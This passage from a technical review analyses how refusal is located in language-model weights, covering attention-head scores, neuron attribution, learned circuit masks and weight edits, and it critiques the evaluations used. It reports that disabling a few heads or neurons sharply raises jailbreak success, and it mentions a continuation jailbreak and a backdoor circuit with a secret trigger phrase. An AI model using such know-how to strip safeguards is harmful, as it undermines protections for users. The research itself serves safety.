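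The scores come from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), a method that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, developed to avoid patching every connection in a model one at a time. Even GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, has 32,491 connections between its attention heads, feed-forward blocks, input and output. Written for a single unit $u$, the score is

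$$\text{score}(u) = (z'_u - z_u)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_u}\Bigl(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\Bigr).$$

Here $z_u$ is the unit's output in the refusing run and $z'_u$ is its output in the complying run. $e$ and $e'$ are the token embeddings of the two inputs, the vectors that enter the first layer. The version of integrated gradients described earlier changes the unit's own value, whereas EAP-IG blends the two inputs and runs the whole model on the blend, so each step gives slopes for all units at once. Hanna and colleagues take five steps, and Kasliwal and colleagues three.

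Hanna and colleagues judge a circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how much of the model's behaviour remains when they replace everything outside the circuit with values from the other input. On six simple tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as circuits based on the slope at a single point, though circuits based on real patching were sometimes even more faithful. Refusal in a modern chat model is a quite different setting. Kasliwal and colleagues acknowledge that the scores do not give a complete causal account and that the method may miss redundant pathways.

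Each of the $N$ pairs gives every unit a score, and Kasliwal and colleagues average the absolute values:

$$S(u) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|\text{score}_i(u)\bigr|.$$

A unit that scores +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half gets $S = 1$, so it ranks above a unit that scores 0.8 every time. The mask can therefore include units that push towards refusal, units that push away from it, and units that do both. This would be a serious flaw if C-Δθ switched the selected units off, but it trains them instead, and training can change each column in whichever direction helps.

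Finally, they rank the units of all layers together and select the top 15% or 20%, depending on the model and the category of harm. No layer has a quota. (Part of the paper describes taking the same fraction of every layer, but that would make all layers equally dense, and the published mask is very uneven.)

On Llama-3.1-8B, the 20% mask is dense in layers 1 to 6 and in the final layer, 31, and sparse in between. Kasliwal and colleagues left out layer 0. They suggest that the early layers form a representation of the request and the final layer determines the output, while the middle layers, which do more of the reasoning, stay mostly unedited. If so, this pattern helps explain why their edits do little harm to general knowledge and maths performance.

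However, this profile is hard to interpret without a comparison. Many behaviours might produce a similar one, because units in the first layers can affect everything that follows and units in the last layer act almost directly on the next token. A mask for an unrelated task would help show whether the profile is specific to refusal.

The number of units is also a problem, because 4,096 per layer matches the width of the residual stream and not the 14,336 neurons, each of which has a column. If Kasliwal and colleagues scored residual coordinates, they used the kind of unit for which Arora and colleagues needed circuits 100 times larger. That may be one reason C-Δθ selects a fifth of all units. If their code then used the same indices to pick columns, the edited columns would have no particular connection to the scores, since residual coordinate 12 does not correspond to neuron 12.

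### Ranking neurons by activation alone

Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, use a much simpler score, which needs no gradients. Their method, contrastive neuron attribution, takes the difference in means that defines the refusal direction and applies it to single neurons:

$$\delta_j^{\ell} = \frac{1}{|P^+|}\sum_{x\in P^+} a_j^{\ell}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|P^-|}\sum_{x\in P^-} a_j^{\ell}(x).$$

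Here $a_j^{\ell}(x)$ is the activation of neuron $j$ in layer $\ell$ at the last token of prompt $x$, $P^+$ is a set of harmful prompts, and $P^-$ is a set of harmless ones. The main test used 100 of each. They rank the neurons of all layers by the size of $\delta$ and select the top 0.1%, which would be about 459 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. They exclude neurons that rank in the top 0.1% on at least 80% of a varied set of prompts, because those neurons respond to almost any prompt.

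Most of the selected neurons lie near the end of the network. Herring and colleagues place them in roughly the last tenth of layers, though their detailed figures show a slightly wider spread. In Llama-3.2-1B, 87% of the top 200 neurons are in the last three of 16 layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, 58% are in the last three of 36 layers, and 95% are in the last quarter.

The concentration of refusal neurons in late layers may not mean that refusal happens late. In the same paper, neurons selected for a task about capital cities are just as concentrated, with 86.5% and 68.5% in the last three layers of the two models. For subject-verb agreement, the figures are 82.5% and 57.5%. This pattern may be partly due to how neurons are scored, since the score compares raw activations across layers. If activations tend to be larger in late layers, late neurons will tend to show larger differences on any task.

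The early layers that are dense in the C-Δθ mask hardly appear here. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a gradient score reflects the large later effects of a small change in an early neuron, while an activation difference does not. The two methods also use different contrasts, and one selects a share of its units 200 times as large as the other does.

Suppressing the selected neurons more than halved refusals in six of eight instruct models, which ranged from 1 to 72 billion parameters. In the other two, refusals fell by 36% and 44%. The text stayed coherent and MMLU scores stayed within about a point of their original level on average, so general damage to the models is an unlikely explanation for the drop. The same intervention changed little in most base models, although these rarely refused anyway. The implications of the base-model result are disputed.

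Activation differences seem to find neurons that contribute to refusal. It is less clear how much these neurons contribute, because Herring and colleagues counted refusals by keyword. They also had a model score the replies with the StrongREJECT rubric, and the scores rose by an average of 31% for the Qwen models but only 6% for the Llama models. Many of the Llama replies apparently dropped the usual refusal phrases without becoming much more harmful.

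The opposite intervention, doubling the activations of the selected neurons, is more relevant to a developer who wants stronger refusal. It has the same effect as doubling the neurons' columns. On a question about picking locks, it made Llama-3.2-1B refuse more firmly but made Qwen2.5-3B produce repetitive text. One example per model is little evidence of how often the edit would work.

### Neurons for the wording of a refusal

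An activation difference leaves out the neuron's column, so a neuron can score highly because it reacts strongly to harmful prompts, even if what it writes has no bearing on refusal. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) addresses this by combining the activation with the column. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, publicised the method, reporting that 50 of the 350,208 feed-forward neurons in Qwen3-4B control its "safety refusal template".

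They begin with a few tokens that usually open a refusal, such as "Sorry", and a few that usually open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". At the first token of the reply, they take the model's average score for the first set minus its average score for the second. This refusal gap is positive when the model is about to refuse. The last matrix of the model turns the final residual vector into token scores, so the gap corresponds to a fixed direction $f$ in the stream. They then run the model on a harmful prompt and on a slightly altered copy that disrupts its recognition of the key words. The importance of neuron $i$ is

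$$I_i = (f^\top d_i)\,(\tilde z_i - z_i),$$

where $d_i$ is the neuron's output column and $z_i$ and $\tilde z_i$ are its activations on the two versions.

Take three neurons and let $f = (0.6, 0.8)$. Ignoring signs, the two kinds of score give opposite rankings.

| Neuron | Activations on the two prompts | Difference | Output column | Column's product with $f$ | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
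| A | 12 and 9 | 3 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 and 0 | 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 | (3, 4) | 5 | 2.5 |

Neuron A has the largest change in activation, but its column is perpendicular to $f$. Neuron C hardly fires, but its column is long and points straight along $f$. (Neuron A could still affect refusal through later layers, which this score doesn't measure.)

In Qwen3-4B, Liu and colleagues used 16 harmful prompts to find their 50 neurons, all in the last seven of 36 layers. Suppressing these neurons reduced the refusal gap by 64%, while suppressing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. When they tested the suppressed model on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, the form of the reply changed for 80% of the prompts, but only three replies counted as compliance, and all three contained disclaimers. The most common change, which affected 57% of the prompts,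 replaced a stock phrase such as "I'm unable to assist with that request" with a warning that the act was illegal and unethical.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the 50 neurons control which kind of refusal the model writes, while the decision not to help comes from elsewhere. A keyword judge could easily have recorded many of those warnings as successful attacks. The same error may explain part of the drop that Herring and colleagues measured, especially in the Llama models.

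The distinction is useful, but the evidence for it is less clear than the conclusion suggests. Another 18% of the AdvBench replies were hard to classify, and some of them began to write the requested story or article. In a separate test on the original 16 prompts, Liu and colleagues report that suppressing the top 50 neurons turned 12 of 14 refusals into compliance. That is hard to reconcile with three out of 520 on AdvBench, though differences in how they classified the replies might explain it. They also copied the neurons' activations from a harmful prompt into six harmless ones, and the model refused all six. So these neurons can apparently trigger a refusal as well as supply its wording. This makes sense because the model writes one token at a time, and a reply that opens with "I can't" will usually go on to refuse.

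Editing these columns may change little more than the phrasing of a refusal. An edit meant to reduce over-refusal might replace "I can't help with that" with a lecture, which is no more useful to the person asking.

Scaling a few columns can change more than phrasing, at least for behaviours other than refusal. Liu and colleagues used the same method to find neurons involved in correcting a user's false claims, and doubled the contribution of ten of them. On 200 questions with false premises, this raised the share that Qwen3-4B corrected from 49% to 63%, and the share that the smaller Qwen3.5-2B corrected from 52% to 88%. The edit required no training. A fivefold increase made the text less coherent.

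### What the scores miss

A neuron can score highly without affecting the behaviour. Liu and colleagues applied their method to six other behaviours in Qwen3-4B, including choosing a language and recalling facts. For each one they found 50 high-scoring neurons in the late layers, but suppressing them had no effect. The activation difference alone is even weaker evidence than this score, which also uses the column.

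Results also vary between models. Suppressing the top neurons reduced the refusal gap by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and had no effect in Gemma-2-9B. Gemma-2 normalises the output of each feed-forward block before adding it to the residual stream, so the columns are not added directly, and each column's contribution depends on the other neurons in the block. The best scoring method also differed between models. With 50 neurons, perturbation probing reduced the gap by 61% in Qwen3-4B, against 52% for the best gradient method. In Llama-3.1-8B, integrated gradients reduced it by 43%, against 30% for perturbation probing.

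All three refusal methods also score units at a single token. Herring and colleagues use the last token of the prompt, Liu and colleagues use the first token of the reply, and Kasliwal and colleagues use the first token the model generates. None of these scores can detect a unit that matters only later in the reply.

The choice of token affects which neurons the search finds. When Liu and colleagues repeated their search at four successive tokens of a refusal, the resulting sets of 50 neurons shared only one to five members. Even at the first token, the sets overlapped by only 30% when the word representing refusal was replaced with an entirely different one. The 50 neurons are better described as neurons for a particular word at a particular position than as the refusal neurons of Qwen3-4B.

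The remaining objection to editing columns is that an edit takes effect in proportion to the neuron's activation and cannot change when the neuron fires. If the activation is 2 on a harmful prompt and 1 on a harmless one, the edit always changes the layer's output half as much on the harmless prompt, and making the edit stronger increases the change on both.

Editing several columns together partly gets around this. Suppose a second neuron fires at 1 on both prompts. Adding a vector $v$ to the first column and subtracting it from the second changes the output by $2v - v = v$ on the harmful prompt and by $v - v = 0$ on the harmless one. The pair separates the two prompts cleanly, although neither neuron does so alone. This is a good reason to train a set of columns jointly instead of adjusting each one according to its own score.

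An edit to a set of columns can only use distinctions already present in the neurons' activations. If a harmful prompt and a harmless one produce the same activations in every selected neuron, the edit will affect both in the same way. Similarly, Kasliwal and colleagues report that their edits tend to fail where the original model only weakly separates harmful from harmless requests. The separation has to come from earlier in the network, including the attention heads that carry information about the request to the position where the reply begins.

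## Attention heads and attention projections as the unit

The template tokens just before a chat model's reply are the same for every prompt, so they enter the first layer as identical vectors whatever the user asked. Feed-forward blocks process each position separately, so any difference between a harmful and a harmless prompt at those positions must have arrived through an attention head.

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) apply the same argument to reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The tokens that end the thinking are fixed text too, so if the model's tendency to refuse changes sharply there, some head has probably brought in information from earlier tokens.

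This shows that refusal needs attention, but not that attention heads compute the decision to refuse. A feed-forward block could detect the danger at the word "bomb", and a head could carry that information forward. Weng and colleagues attribute recognising harm mainly to attention and writing refusal mainly to feed-forward blocks. Still, unlike a column edit, an edit to a head can change what information reaches a neuron and therefore when the neuron fires.

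### Scoring one head at a time

Most work on "safety heads" starts from Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*. Their score, Ships, compares the model's next-token probabilities on a harmful prompt $q$ with and without head $h$:

$$\text{Ships}(q, h) = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid q)\,\|\,p_{\setminus h}(\cdot \mid q)\bigr).$$

The reasoning is that a well-trained chat model almost always refuses such prompts and that disabling most heads changes little. So if disabling one head does shift the probabilities, the shift is probably away from refusal.

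The score doesn't distinguish heads that affect whether the model refuses from heads that affect only how it words a refusal. Suppose the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9, and "Sure" and "Unfortunately" 0.05 each. Disabling one head lowers "Sorry" to 0.5 and raises "Sure" to 0.45. Disabling another head also lowers "Sorry" to 0.5 but raises "Unfortunately" to 0.45. Both heads score 0.42, though only disabling the first makes the model more likely to comply.

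A second version of Ships scores a head on a whole set of prompts. Zhou and colleagues collect the final-layer activations for all the harmful prompts, extract the few main patterns in them, and measure the angles between those patterns before and after disabling the head. If the main pattern pointed along $(1, 0)$ before and $(0.6, 0.8)$ after, the angle would be about 53 degrees. This version also measures the size of a change but not its direction. Scoring every head took about 6 GPU hours, compared with an estimated 850 for methods that generate full replies.

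Disabling a single attention head can make a chat model much more vulnerable to attack. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, disabling the top-scoring head for each prompt raised the average attack success rate from 4% to 64%. In Vicuna-7B, another chat model built on Llama 2, the rate rose from 27% to 55%. When Zhou and colleagues disabled each of Llama-2's 1,024 heads in turn, only a few had much effect. Scores on general tasks fell little, so broad damage to the model is a less likely explanation for the higher attack success rates.

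These rates come from a keyword judge. Zhou and colleagues extended the usual list of refusal phrases after reading some of the outputs, and counted very short or repetitive replies as harmless. The list includes common words such as "However", so the judge will have missed some harmful answers. It will also have counted some harmless replies as successful attacks because they contained none of the listed words. The jump from 4% to 64% is too large to dismiss, but the exact figures are less reliable.

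### What a head reads and what it adds

Suppose a head at the reply position attends to three tokens, "build", "a" and "bomb". Before weighting, their contributions along the refusal direction are 1, 0 and 5. With attention weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the head adds 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.1 along that direction.

There are two ways to disable the head. If its queries or keys carry no information, all the match scores are equal, so the head attends evenly to the three tokens and adds the average of their values, 2. If its values shrink to zero, the head still attends mostly to "bomb" but adds 0.

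Zhou and colleagues found that disabling the queries or keys of one to five heads in Llama-2, which blurs the heads' contribution, raised attack success by 58 to 72 percentage points. Disabling the values of one to five heads raised it by three points at most, even though this removes their contribution entirely. The researchers conclude that these heads matter because they pick out the harmful content of a request.

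This comparison has two problems. First, the search for important heads ran separately for each method, and the two top-ten lists hardly overlapped, so the figures describe different heads. Second, a head that attends evenly to everything still writes to the residual stream, and its output is probably unlike anything the later layers received in training. Some of the lost refusals may come from this unusual input rather than from the loss of a safety signal. The contrast was also much weaker in Vicuna, where the two methods had about the same effect on one of the two test sets.

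Later evidence also suggests that models can often still refuse without their top-scoring heads. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) reports that removing up to 20 of these heads left nearly all refusals intact in versions of Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues put the attention weights of the base Llama 2 model into the chat model and left everything else unchanged. The combined model was nearly as safe as the original chat model. The heads that supply information about harm therefore seem to come mostly from pretraining, which would explain why Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna share many of their top-scoring heads. The result also suggests that Llama 2's refusal training did not depend much on changes to attention. A developer who edits attention to strengthen refusal would be changing a part of the model that the original training could apparently have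 left alone.

### How many heads, and where

Later studies agree that some heads matter more than others, but they disagree about which ones and how many. The most important head that Zhou and colleagues found in Llama-2 is in one of the first layers. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, found the important heads mostly in the middle and upper layers of the same model. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) looked for heads by where the first generated token attends and found the most influential ones in the lower layers.

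The scoring methods probably explain much of this. Huang and colleagues project each head's output onto the refusal direction, which can miss an early head that affects refusal through later blocks. Ships can still detect such a head. Huang and colleagues also use only harmful prompts and take the absolute value of the projection, so a head that writes towards refusal on every prompt, or one that writes against it, can rank as high as a head that responds to harm.

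The counts differ even more. Zhou and colleagues saw the largest effect with groups of about three heads. Huang and colleagues needed tens of heads, and their example from Llama 3 involves 50 of its 1,024. (They also propose a training method that spreads safety over more heads.) *First Token Matters* (2026) ranks heads by the sum of the EAP-IG scores for their outgoing connections and selects 200 per model, about a fifth of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B and a quarter of those in Qwen2.5-7B. In each case the researchers chose where to cut a ranked list, so these numbers don't measure how many safety heads a model has. But it is hard to argue from them that one to five heads carry refusal in chat models generally.

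### Adjusting heads to strengthen refusal

Two groups have tried to make models refuse more by changing their attention heads. Yin and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a reasoning model would refuse from its internal state. In poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high during thinking and dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. They then ran each head's output at that point through the probe separately and found a few heads that strongly lowered the predicted chance of refusal. With a selection cut-off of 3%, switching off the selected heads brought attack success below 10%.

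They don't recommend this as a fix. A head that suppresses refusal may also serve unrelated tasks, later layers can partly compensate for a disabled head, and switching off many heads can make the generated text break down. The main results also leave out refusals of harmless requests. Instead, they used the probe to choose 700 training examples for ordinary fine-tuning. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, this cut the attack success rate from about 32% to 5% in one model and from 31% to 3% in another.

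Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, amplified heads that support refusal and tested the effect on a jailbreak that exploits a model's tendency to continue whatever text it is given. Multiplying the output of three heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat by five reduced attack success from 26% to 16% on JailbreakBench and from 58% to 16% on MaliciousInstruct, another set of 100 requests.

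Their full method also identifies heads that favour continuing the text. For each new token, it runs the model once normally, once with the refusal-supporting heads amplified, and once with the continuation heads amplified. It then adds the difference between the two amplified runs' token scores to the normal scores.

| Qwen2.5-7B | JailbreakBench attack success | MaliciousInstruct attack success | MMLU | IFEval |
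|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 36% | 68% | 74.1 | 72.5 |
| Same method, random heads | 30% | 67% | 74.0 | 65.1 |
| Same method, selected heads | 9% | 7% | 71.8 | 61.6 |

The random-head control makes this fairly good evidence that the selected heads matter. However, about two-thirds of the loss in instruction following, 7.4 points out of 10.9, occurs even with random heads. Training a copy of the model to imitate the amplified one removed nearly all of the loss and kept the gain in safety, but this step uses LoRA and isn't an edit to the heads. Deng and colleagues generated only 32 tokens per reply, and none of these four measures counts refusals of harmless requests.

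The selected heads also seem to have different functions in different models. Deng and colleagues reversed the usual responses, so that the model should accept harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. Amplifying the heads in Llama-2 raised the share of harmful requests the model identified from 89.0% to 96.2%, which suggests that these heads help it recognise harm. In Qwen2.5, the share fell from 97.1% to 44.6%, apparently because amplifying the heads made the model refuse harmful requests it was supposed to accept. What a labelled safety head does in one model may therefore be a poor guide to what a similar-looking head does in another.

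### Attention blocks compared with feed-forward blocks

All of these studies searched only among heads, so they couldn't have found that something else mattered more. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, by Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, searches attention and feed-forward blocks together. It treats each block as one unit, so an attention block includes all the heads in its layer.

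For each of four models, they estimated a refusal direction at the layer where intervening on it had the greatest effect. They then looked for a small set of earlier blocks that could reproduce the effect. They counted a set as sufficient if removing the direction from its blocks' outputs weakened refusal nearly as much as removing it from the residual stream.

Trying every combination is impossible, since 39 candidates already give more than 500 billion sets. Siu and colleagues instead start with all the candidates and discard them one at a time, in two stages:

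1. They repeatedly drop the block that matters least to how far harmful prompts lie along the refusal direction, and stop before the remaining set loses more than 5% of the full effect. This needs no generated text.
2. They repeatedly drop the block whose removal lowers attack success least, as judged from full replies, and stop when any further removal would cost more than five percentage points.

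The selected sets contain 28–48% of the candidates and reproduce 88–101% of the effect. The blocks left out had much less effect, though they still had some in two models. Layer numbers in the table start at 0.

| Model | Share of candidates | Effect reproduced | Effect using about half the coordinates | Feed-forward blocks kept | Attention blocks kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48.1% | 88.3% | 85.7% | 4, 6–12 | 4, 6, 9, 10, 11 |
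| Qwen3-4B | 28.2% | 90.9% | 87.8% | 6, 12, 14–18 | 12, 14, 16, 18 |
| Phi-4-Mini | 37.9% | 96.5% | 93.2% | 4, 6–13 | 9, 13 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 28.6% | 100.5% | 98.6% | 9–16 | 8, 11 |

The figure for Mistral is inflated because the baseline, an intervention at a single point in the residual stream, is fairly weak in this model. The same set reproduces about 92% of the effect of suppressing the direction in every candidate block.

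The sets are also not unique. When Siu and colleagues broke ties at random, pairs of runs on the same model had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.66 to 0.88, and 8 to 12 blocks appeared in every run. Attack success stayed within about five points of the original at every threshold setting except the loosest first-stage threshold, which lowered it by about 20 points in Qwen3-4B and 18 in Phi-4-Mini. Siu and colleagues say the five-point range holds for all the thresholds they used, but their own figures contradict this.

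The search covers only the blocks before the layer where they estimated the direction, roughly the first half of each network, so it could not have included the late neurons that Herring and colleagues and Liu and colleagues found.

### Large contributions from attention, more blocks from the feed-forward side

Siu and colleagues conclude that attention provides the dominant signal separating harmful from harmless prompts. In all four models, the block that contributes most to the refusal direction is an attention block. Yet their table contains 32 feed-forward blocks and only 13 attention blocks.

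Both results can hold because a block's contribution to the refusal direction counts only the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, whereas suppression removes everything the block adds along that direction, including what it adds on every prompt.

Suppose an attention block adds 3 along the refusal direction on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, while four feed-forward blocks each add 2 on harmful prompts and 1.5 on harmless ones. The attention block accounts for 3 of the total difference of 5, and each feed-forward block for only 0.5. But on a harmful prompt the five blocks add 11, with 8 coming from the feed-forward blocks, so a search based on suppression has to keep most of those four.

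Siu and colleagues observed something close to this. Feed-forward blocks generally wrote towards refusal on both harmful and harmless prompts, while several attention blocks did so on harmful prompts but wrote nothing, or wrote against refusal, on harmless ones. In Qwen3-4B, however, two of the selected feed-forward blocks added less along the refusal direction on harmful prompts than on harmless ones.

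Scaling up the four feed-forward blocks in the example by half to strengthen refusal would add 4 on harmful prompts but also 3 on harmless ones, which risks over-refusal. Scaling up the attention block by half would add 1.5 on harmful prompts and nothing on harmless ones. On this evidence, attention blocks are the more selective target, even though they are a minority of the selected sets. Siu and colleagues did not test this, since they only suppressed refusal. Whole blocks are also crude units, because a feed-forward block that is not selective on average could easily contain neurons that respond selectively to harm.

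### Half of the coordinates

Siu and colleagues also kept only the residual coordinates where the refusal direction has its largest entries, stopping once those accounted for 95% of its squared length. This took 51–54% of the coordinates, and the selected blocks still reproduced 86–99% of the original effect. They interpret this as a sign that the residual stream has a privileged basis, in which refusal lines up with particular coordinates.

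The numbers don't support this very well. If the entries of a vector are drawn from a normal distribution, the largest 55% of them account for 95% of its squared length. The refusal directions are barely more concentrated than that. The shortened vector's success is also unsurprising, because its cosine similarity with the full one is $\sqrt{0.95}$, or about 0.97.

The control rotated the direction at random, left the model's activations unchanged, and kept the same number of coordinates. The effect fell from 97–102% of the baseline to 1–11%. As described, however, this control changes the direction as well as the choice of coordinates. Rotating $(3, 4)$ by a quarter turn gives the perpendicular vector $(-4, 3)$, so intervening along the new vector leaves the old direction untouched. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random rotation nearly always gives an almost perpendicular vector,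 which should fail even with every coordinate included. A better test would rotate the activations too.

The result for blocks doesn't depend on any of this, but there is little reason to treat single residual coordinates as units for editing refusal.

### Heads as editing units

Attention heads are fewer and larger than feed-forward neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and 458,752 neurons. Each head has about a million weights of its own in its query and output matrices, while a neuron's output column has 4,096. Heads in this model also share key and value matrices in groups of four, so editing one head's key or value matrix also changes the other three heads in its group.

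Splitting a head into smaller pieces doesn't help much. For any rotation $R$ of its value vectors,

$$W_O \sum_s \alpha_{ts} v_s = (W_O R^\top) \sum_s \alpha_{ts}\,(R v_s),$$

so the same head can be written with entirely different columns in its output matrix. The columns of a feed-forward output projection belong to particular neurons, but those of a head's output matrix have no such anchor. An edit can still train the whole matrix. Like a column edit, it would then change what the head writes and leave alone what it attends to.

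Edits to queries and keys have a different limit. They change only the attention weights, which are positive and sum to one, so the head's output is still a weighted average of what it can copy from each token. If none of this points towards refusal, no edit to the queries or keys can make the head's output do so. In the "build a bomb" example, the head adds 4.1 along the refusal direction. Editing its queries and keys could raise this to at most 5, by putting all its attention on "bomb", whereas doubling its output matrix would raise it to 8.2.

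The same limit gives some protection against over-refusal. If the most that any token in a harmless request would add is 0.5, changing the queries and keys can't push the head's contribution above 0.5. Query and key edits seem best suited to cases where the model already has the right information at an earlier token but fails to bring it to the reply.

Researchers need not choose between heads and neurons in advance. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) used a learned search over both, which selected 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons.

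## Letting a learned mask choose among all the weight matrices

A search restricted to attention heads or output columns can't show that those were the right units to search. The alternative is to search many kinds of units at once by training a mask, with one entry per unit, to find a set that produces the behaviour.

Searching over sets of units also avoids some of the problems of scoring them one at a time. It can switch off both members of a pair when each would compensate for the loss of the other. Units do interact. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, intervened on pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 small and found that the joint effect on gender bias often differed from the sum of the separate effects. Researchers can also train a mask on complete replies, whereas the column scores described earlier use a single token.

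### How SafeEvo extracts a circuit

In *SafeEvo*, Yu and colleagues let the mask choose among all rows of the gate, up and down projections. Llama-3-8B has 14,336 gate rows, 14,336 up rows and 4,096 down rows in each of its 32 layers, so the mask has 1,048,576 entries. It doesn't cover attention weights, which stay in place. Each down row corresponds to a residual coordinate, so the mask can't select a neuron's output column.

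The mask splits each projection into two parts. If $M$ is a diagonal matrix with the mask's zeros and ones on its diagonal, then

$$W h = M W h + (I - M) W h.$$

The *circuit* keeps only the first term in every projection, and the *complement* keeps only the second. The weights stay frozen while gradient descent adjusts the mask to reduce

$$L = L_{\text{refuse}}(\text{circuit}) + L_{\text{comply}}(\text{complement}) + \lambda \sum_{W} \frac{1}{n_W}\sum_{i=1}^{n_W} \tilde m_{W,i}.$$

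The first term is low when the circuit gives high probability to refusals of harmful prompts. The second is low when the complement gives high probability to compliant answers, so it penalises masks that leave redundant refusal weights outside the circuit. The last term is a sparsity penalty, where $n_W$ is the number of rows in matrix $W$ and $\tilde m_{W,i}$ is a soft mask value between 0 and 1.

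Training uses soft values because gradient descent can't move a zero gradually to a one. When the model runs, a row is fully on if its soft value is above 0.5 and fully off otherwise. This step function has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so an ordinary gradient would leave the mask unchanged. The straight-through estimator computes gradients as if the model had used the soft value instead. For example, one update might lower a row's soft value from 0.6 to 0.55, which leaves the row on, and a later one might lower it to 0.49, which switches the row off.

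Without this estimator, the mask could come to rely on rows scaled down to 0.3, which rounding then sets to zero. In *SafeSeek*, an earlier paper with the same lead author, Yu and colleagues tried training without it. Switching off the units selected this way weakened refusal much less and damaged other abilities more. The remaining model scored 41.9% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% with the estimator.

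### Does the isolated circuit still recognise harm?

SafeEvo's main test measures refusals of harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset that played no part in training the masks.

| Model | Density of circuit | Whole model refuses | Circuit alone refuses | Complement alone refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.74% | 48.04% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 35.15% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.75% | 15.63% | 100% | 0% |

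Yu and colleagues conclude that models contain a weak but complete refusal circuit before any refusal training. The appendices list the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, so this conclusion is safer for the other two models. Switching off the circuit in the whole model also cut refusals on HarmBench to below 1%, far lower than in the random control described earlier.

However, a circuit that also refused harmless requests, such as one for a soup recipe, would do just as well in this table. The loss includes no harmless prompts, so training doesn't reward the circuit for telling them apart from harmful ones. The appendices also report the isolated circuit only on harmful prompts. Indiscriminate refusal seems quite likely, especially in Mistral, where the circuit refuses every harmful request tested and the whole model refuses about one in six. If the circuit had preserved the model's way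 of deciding, it should have refused roughly the same requests as the model.

*SafeSeek* shows that the missing test is feasible. In that paper, Yu and colleagues also isolated a circuit for a backdoor, a behaviour that training had tied to a secret phrase. The circuit's training loss covered prompts with and without the phrase, and the circuit produced the behaviour on every prompt with the phrase and almost none without it. For the safety circuit, they report only attack success on harmful prompts. This was zero in Llama-3.1-8B, but a model that produces gibberish would also score zero.

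SafeEvo's appendices also weaken the result. The circuit-alone test used 50 prompts, and 50 refusals out of 50 are compatible with a true refusal rate of about 94%. The whole-model rates of 48.04% and 35.15% presumably come from a different sample, because 50 prompts can only produce multiples of 2%.

The reported masks are also not simply the ones that training produced. After 50 updates, Yu and colleagues ranked all the rows and kept a set number of them. The lowest-ranked row they kept had a soft value of about 0.62, while training had switched on anything above 0.5. The final circuit therefore probably leaves out rows that were on during training, which brings back the mismatch that the straight-through estimator was meant to prevent. It also means that the low density is partly a choice of cut-off. (For Llama the appendix lists 10,376 rows, which is 0.99% of the candidates and not 0.74%.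 The published density may count weights instead of rows.)

Masking rows separately can also leave a neuron working in neither the circuit nor its complement. A neuron's activation is the product of a gate part and an up part, so it is zero if the mask removes either row. In the four-neuron block from the first section, suppose the circuit gets gate rows 1 and 2, up rows 2 and 3, and down rows 1 and 3. Only neuron 2 has both its input rows. It would normally add $(0, 2, 2)$, but the second residual coordinate is masked, so the circuit outputs $(0, 0, 2)$. In the complement, only neuron 4 has both input rows, and the mask removes the two coordinates it writes to, so the output is zero. The two outputs don't add up to the whole block's output of $(-2, 2, 5)$, partly because neuron 1 contributes to the block but is inactive in both parts.

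So splitting the rows exactly does not split the behaviour exactly. Llama's isolated circuit keeps all of the model's attention, but at most 5,188 of its 458,752 neurons (about 1%) can fire, because each needs two of the 10,376 selected rows. If the circuit can still detect harm, attention may be responsible for much of that ability.

### When a neuron fires and what it writes

The best reason to include input projections is that they allow a kind of edit that output columns don't. In Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, as *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) sets out, the function $\phi$ that acts on the gate part of a neuron's activation is

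$$\text{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

A neuron detects a direction through its input rows and writes through its output column. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) distinguishes neurons that strengthen the direction they detect, neurons that weaken it, and neurons that write something different.

In a toy example, a model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process. The first coordinate of $h$ represents the word "kill" and the second represents whether the target is a person. A question about killing a person gives $h = (2, 1)$, and the question about the process gives $h = (2, 0)$. One neuron has gate row $(1, 0)$, up row $(0.5, 0)$ and an output column equal to the unit refusal direction. Its activation is SiLU(2) × 1 = 1.76 on both prompts.

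| Edit | Added along refusal direction, person | Added along refusal direction, process |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| Halve the output column | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Change the gate row to (0, 2) | 1.76 | 0 |
| Change the up row to (−0.5, 2) | 1.76 | −1.76 |

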